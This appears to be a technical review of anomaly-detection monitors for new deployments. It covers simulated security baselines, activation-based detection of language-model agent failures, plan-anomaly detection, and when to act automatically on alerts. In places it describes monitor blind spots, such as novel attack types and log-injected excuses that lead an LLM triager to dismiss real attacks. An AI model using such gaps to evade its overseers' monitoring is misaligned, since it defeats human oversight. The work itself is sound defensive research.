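The test environment is a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. It has 200 people, 343 devices, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. The monitor keeps baselines for people, devices, services, jobs and containers, not for language-model agents. The comparison is still useful because the monitor starts with no history and warms up for only 12 hours.

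Each main run lasts 36 hours. The simulator inserts 26 types of attack, such as one account appearing in two distant cities within minutes, along with harmless work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups. The baselines cover 16 kinds of behaviour and keep learning after the warm-up. They raise an alert when an entity does something for the first time, such as opening a new application, or when a volume is far from its mean.

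Over ten runs, these baselines detected 56% of attacks, with 317 false positives a day. When Canale ranked the alerts by score and stopped at ten false positives a day, the baselines detected 7%.

Combining signals did much better. Each signal has a score s between 0 and 1, which the monitor discounts by the number of times a day, f, that its rule fires:

w = s/(1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.16 if it fires 40 times. The monitor then updates the entity's risk r to 1 − (1−r)(1−w), where w is the signal's weight. The risk halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7 and either two distinct signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5. Two signals that each weigh 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, which is enough for an alert.

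| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines alone | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Signals combined by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| The same, with tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk also passed between linked entities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The combined methods also take input from hand-written rules that use tables such as the device inventory, so the improvement doesn't come from the baselines alone. During the warm-up, the tuned versions learn which rules fire on harmless activity and suppress those rules. This requires someone to know that the activity is harmless, which is hard to establish for a new agent.

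The tuned versions also did well mainly on familiar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after finalizing the rules. The best method found 30% of cases of those ten types, compared with 97% of cases of the original types.

Ranking alerts up to the tenth false positive requires knowing which alerts are false, but a working monitor has to set its threshold in advance. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others, the tuned combinations found almost the same share of attacks and averaged 9 to 11 false positives a day. But each combined method exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven worlds.

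The simulation also contains about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. With one attack a week, the rarity-weighted method would raise about 140 false positives for each attack it found, even within the budget of ten a day. Ranking also gets harder as a company grows. With ten times the people and traffic, the baselines' false positives rose from 318 to 2,700 a day.

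### Time of day, legitimate change and real logs

The original baselines did not measure some important volumes, such as the number of database rows each account reads, so every method that worked within the alert budget missed three kinds of data theft. Canale added baselines for the rows each account reads from each table, by hour of the day, and for the bytes copied between sites. In the recommended system, these found 29 of the 39 cases it had missed and raised overall detection from 71% to 80%, without adding any false positives. Canale notes that this is a targeted fix, written after the gap was known.

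Most of the gain came from measuring the right volume rather than from separating the hours. A version that ignored the hour found 24 of the 39 cases, five fewer than the version that separated them. The whole difference was in copying between sites, where it caught 2 of 14 cases instead of 7. Nightly backups raise that traffic about thirtyfold, so an unusual copy is hard to distinguish from normal variation over the day if the hour is ignored, much as a long lookup is hard to distinguish from research sessions.

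A baseline for a given hour needs at least five past values. Without them, it falls back to other hours, then to the account's other tables, then to other accounts that read the same table. In a 36-hour run, no clock hour occurs more than twice, so the hourly row counts must nearly always have used the fallback. Copying traffic arrives in ten-minute windows, which give six values per hour. An agent's monitor could use the same order of fallbacks, but it would gain little from hourly baselines in its first few days.

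Legitimate changes moderately increased false alarms. When the simulation added a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, the baselines' false positives rose from 317 to 393 a day. The rarity-weighted combination's false positives rose from 30 to 35 a day, and its detection rate within the budget fell from 49% to 44%.

The results on real logs were much worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory published 58 days of authentication records, containing 1.05 billion events, and marked the attacks carried out by a test team. After a seven-day warm-up, per-entity baselines found 37% of 169 attack cases, with 32,000 false positives a day. With a limit of ten false positives a day, or even 100, they found none. A combination that included a neural network produced the only success within the limit, a single alert whose evidence covered 19 of the cases.

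Canale attributes this to having only one kind of log, in which the attackers' logins looked like millions of legitimate first-time logins. Detailed system logs from a single real computer gave a similar result. Baselines detected all three labelled attacks but raised 51,000 false positives a day, and no method detected any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

On a synthetic set of insider-threat logs with a 30-day warm-up, the ranking of methods reversed. Plain baselines found 53% of cases within the budget, compared with 30% for the rarity-weighted combination that had done well in the main simulation. The longer warm-up may have helped, but the data differ in too many other ways to tell. Canale's detection experiments don't vary the length of the warm-up or separate results by an entity's age.

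### Tests on language-model agents

Rath's drift study and Narayanan and Nagaraj's threshold test both used simulated behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a baseline on actual runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. They aimed to detect silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task undone without an error message, usually by giving up and handing the customer to a person. The agent handled airline and retail requests from τ-bench while another model played the customer.

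The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so it can reliably tell success from failure. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded, and only these form the baseline. At each step, just before the agent acts, the detector records the model's activations, which are 4,096 numbers from inside its neural network. If h is this list of numbers, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over successful runs, the step's score is

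‖(h − μ)/σ‖/√4096

A step's score is a typical z-score across all the numbers, and a run's score is its highest step score. Naagarajan and Streif leave a successful run out of the baseline when scoring it.

The reported measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

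| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| Verdict of another language model | 0.433 |

An operator who uses a hosted model usually can't record its activations. Without them, the best signal in the table is the number of steps. But how well simple signals work depends heavily on the task. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 for airline requests, where failing runs were longer, but 0.456 for retail, where they were slightly shorter.

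The text embedding also did worse when a different model wrote the customer's messages. In a smaller set of runs, its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation score's AUROC changed little. A text baseline built during staff testing could likewise become less useful once real customers arrive.

In most of the failures, the agent gave up. In a subset without tool errors, the activation score reached only 0.624. These results don't show whether the method would detect an agent that completes its task while leaking data.

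The alarm would also be of limited use at realistic failure rates. Combining activations, text and tool errors, it caught 63% of failures at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that 25% of its alarms would be true if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. At the rate of one in 1,000 used above, only 0.6% of its alarms would be true.

### Small baselines and unfamiliar tasks

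Naagarajan and Streif tested smaller baselines on a set of 165 runs, 21 of them successful. With all 21 successful runs as the baseline, the AUROC for activations was 0.842. It stayed above 0.81 with as few as five runs and was 0.803 with three. This suggests that a few successful runs are enough to rank later ones.

These numbers are too favourable because the baseline includes the successful runs being compared with it. Leaving each run out in turn lowers the 21-run figure to 0.781, below the reported figure for three runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC rose only from 0.678 with three successful runs to 0.702 with 50, so ranking does seem to need few examples.

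The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates by baseline size, and a detector that ranks runs well after five examples could still lack a threshold that keeps false alarms to 10%. If the runs are exchangeable, even a threshold set at the highest score from five successful runs would flag one new normal run in six on average.

The same runs give some evidence on contaminated baselines. When 30% of the supposedly successful runs had actually failed, the AUROC hardly changed for activations but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for the text embedding. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so failed runs have little effect on an average over steps. This does not protect against a leak that occurs in every session.

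The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is inconsistent. Naagarajan and Streif report that, in their larger set of runs, a baseline from airline work performed nearly as well on retail work, and vice versa. Yet they warn in their limitations section that the baseline "does not transfer cleanly between domains" and that each deployment needs its own calibration.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, instead trains one model on normal plans from many tasks. One part of the model converts the request into a vector, and another converts the sequence of steps. Training moves the vectors of matching requests and plans closer together and teaches the model to reconstruct valid sequences. The model then flags plans that don't fit the request or have an unusual structure. Because it learns from other agents' work, it could score a new agent's first session, but training took 5,752 normal sequences, which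 the support agent would need 288 days to produce.

GPT-5 created the test anomalies by inserting one to three inappropriate steps into normal plans. The detector caught 91% of them, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The test had 1,000 normal and 836 altered plans, so these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct at the same rates.

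Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 sequences from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures by groups of agents. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and this one may have flagged sequences only because they were unfamiliar. The paper doesn't report results for smaller training sets.

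None of these tests follows agents from their first session and measures how false alarms change with age.

### Measuring reliability by agent age

An operator with records from earlier deployments can run that test. The replay should use only what the monitor could have known at the time:

1. Put each agent's sessions in the order in which they finished.
2. Score each session with a baseline from earlier sessions only, then update the baseline.
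3. Build any fleet prior from data that existed on that date. An agent launched in March must not borrow from sessions in June.
4. Fix thresholds, smoothing constants and prior strengths on one group of agents, then test them on another.
5. Report false alarms and detection separately for each range of ages, such as sessions 6–10, 11–20 and 21–50.

Historical logs rarely contain enough known misbehaviour to measure detection, so the operator has to insert faults. For the support agent, these could include a single 20-call lookup, an extra call in every session, or a gradual rise in calls. The operator should start each fault at several points in the agent's deployment, including the first session, and leave it in the record so that the replay shows how soon the monitor stops flagging it.

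Canale's simulator can produce two versions of the same world that differ only in the events under test. Replaying an agent's record with and without a fault would similarly separate the fault's effect from chance. Canale's tuned methods did badly on new attack types, so someone other than the monitor's designer should write some of the faults.

The next table shows what such a report might contain, using figures calculated for a normally distributed call count with a true mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2. The fault is a lookup with 12 calls. The prediction limits keep the average false-alarm rate at 0.27% throughout.

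| Earlier lookups | False alarms, plain three-sigma limits | Fault detected, plain limits | Fault detected, prediction limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 85% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 92% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 97% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.5% | over 99% | 99% |

A single average over the agent's first 200 sessions would hide most of this change. It would mainly reflect sessions after the 50th, when the monitor looks good but operators no longer need to take special care.

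AUROC can also stay high when a threshold fails. In a separate experiment on malicious software, Canale trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

The main difficulty is the small number of agents. The 11th to 20th sessions of twelve earlier deployments total only 120. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, there is a 30% chance that none of them will produce a false alarm. Sessions scored against the same baseline also share its errors, so the results should show the spread between agents as well as the average. An operator can create more replays by starting at random points in a mature agent's record, but these won't include the changes typical of an agent's first weeks.

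### Using an uncertain score

A monitor can report the uncertainty with the score. Suppose ten lookups have a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 2, and the next lookup has 12 calls. Its score is 4, but a 90% interval for how many standard deviations it truly lies above the mean runs from about 2.3 to 5.5. If calls are normally distributed, a count that high would occur about once in 90 sessions at the low end of the interval and once in 50 million at the high end. With the same mean and standard deviation from 50 lookups, the interval would be 3.3 to 4.7. These intervals cover only sampling error, so they would be too narrow if the task mix had changed.

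The monitor can also use the interval to decide when to abstain. With a threshold of 3, it can raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above 3, call the session normal when the whole interval lies below 3, and otherwise abstain. It would abstain on the 12-call lookup after ten sessions and raise an alarm after 50. It should also abstain when a task has no baseline. The operator has to count abstentions separately, because a monitor that abstains on most of an agent's early work will appear to have very few false alarms.

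A person can review sessions that have no verdict. The reviewer doesn't need a precise threshold and can, for example, read the day's two highest-scoring sessions and one chosen at random to look for misses. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for review. In Canale's simulation, analysts who examined the ten highest-ranked cases each day would have found 46% of attacks with the best method and 25% with tuned rules alone.

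A language model can reduce how many alerts people must review, but it can also dismiss real attacks. The two Gemini models that Canale tested removed about 90% of false positives, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Attackers who could write to the logs made this worse by adding plausible excuses, such as a claim that a team had authorised an urgent repair.

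Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went directly to analysts, and the model could close others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated worlds, this reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without missing any attacks, but in three new worlds the model dismissed four attacks. A monitor for a new agent would need a limit based on more than the score, because a poor baseline can give a harmful session a low score.

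Fixed rules can block forbidden actions while the score is still unreliable, but when used for alerts they can raise as many false alarms as a bad baseline. Canale's 29 fixed patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. The operator can record the statistical score from the start and let it trigger alarms only after replays show an acceptable false-alarm rate for agents of the same age.

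### Acting automatically on early scores

The main argument for automatic action is speed, because an agent can issue a refund or send a file before anyone reads an alert. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Automatic containment also needed 6 reviews a day instead of 76.

However, the system contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. That error rate looks low partly because the simulation includes so many attacks. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the system still made two mistakes a day, at most 7% of its actions would be correct. The system also acted on a language model's verdicts, not directly on baseline scores.

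Suppose acting on an alarm prevents harm L if the alarm is true and causes harm C if it is false. Acting then does more good than harm on average when L/C exceeds the number of false alarms per true one. In the opening example, that number is 12 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 62 at 5%. Holding a large refund for an hour could easily meet that test because the delay does little harm and is reversible, but shutting down the support desk's agent probably would not.

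False-alarm rates also vary around the average by chance. When limits are estimated from five sessions, a tenth of agents have rates of 12% or more. If such an agent runs 20 sessions a day, automatic blocking would interrupt its normal work at least twice a day on average. The blocked sessions would leave incomplete traces, making the baseline harder to improve, as in the loop that Marín and Chaudhary describe.

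Waiting for a person also has drawbacks. A new agent may have a serious fault from its first session, and a reviewer who sees dozens of false alarms for each true one may stop reading carefully. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. A statistical score based on only a few sessions rarely justifies that confidence by itself, so the case for automatic action depends mostly on how little damage a mistake would do. For example, a monitor could respond to an early score by pausing one tool call for approval while the rest of the agent's work continues.
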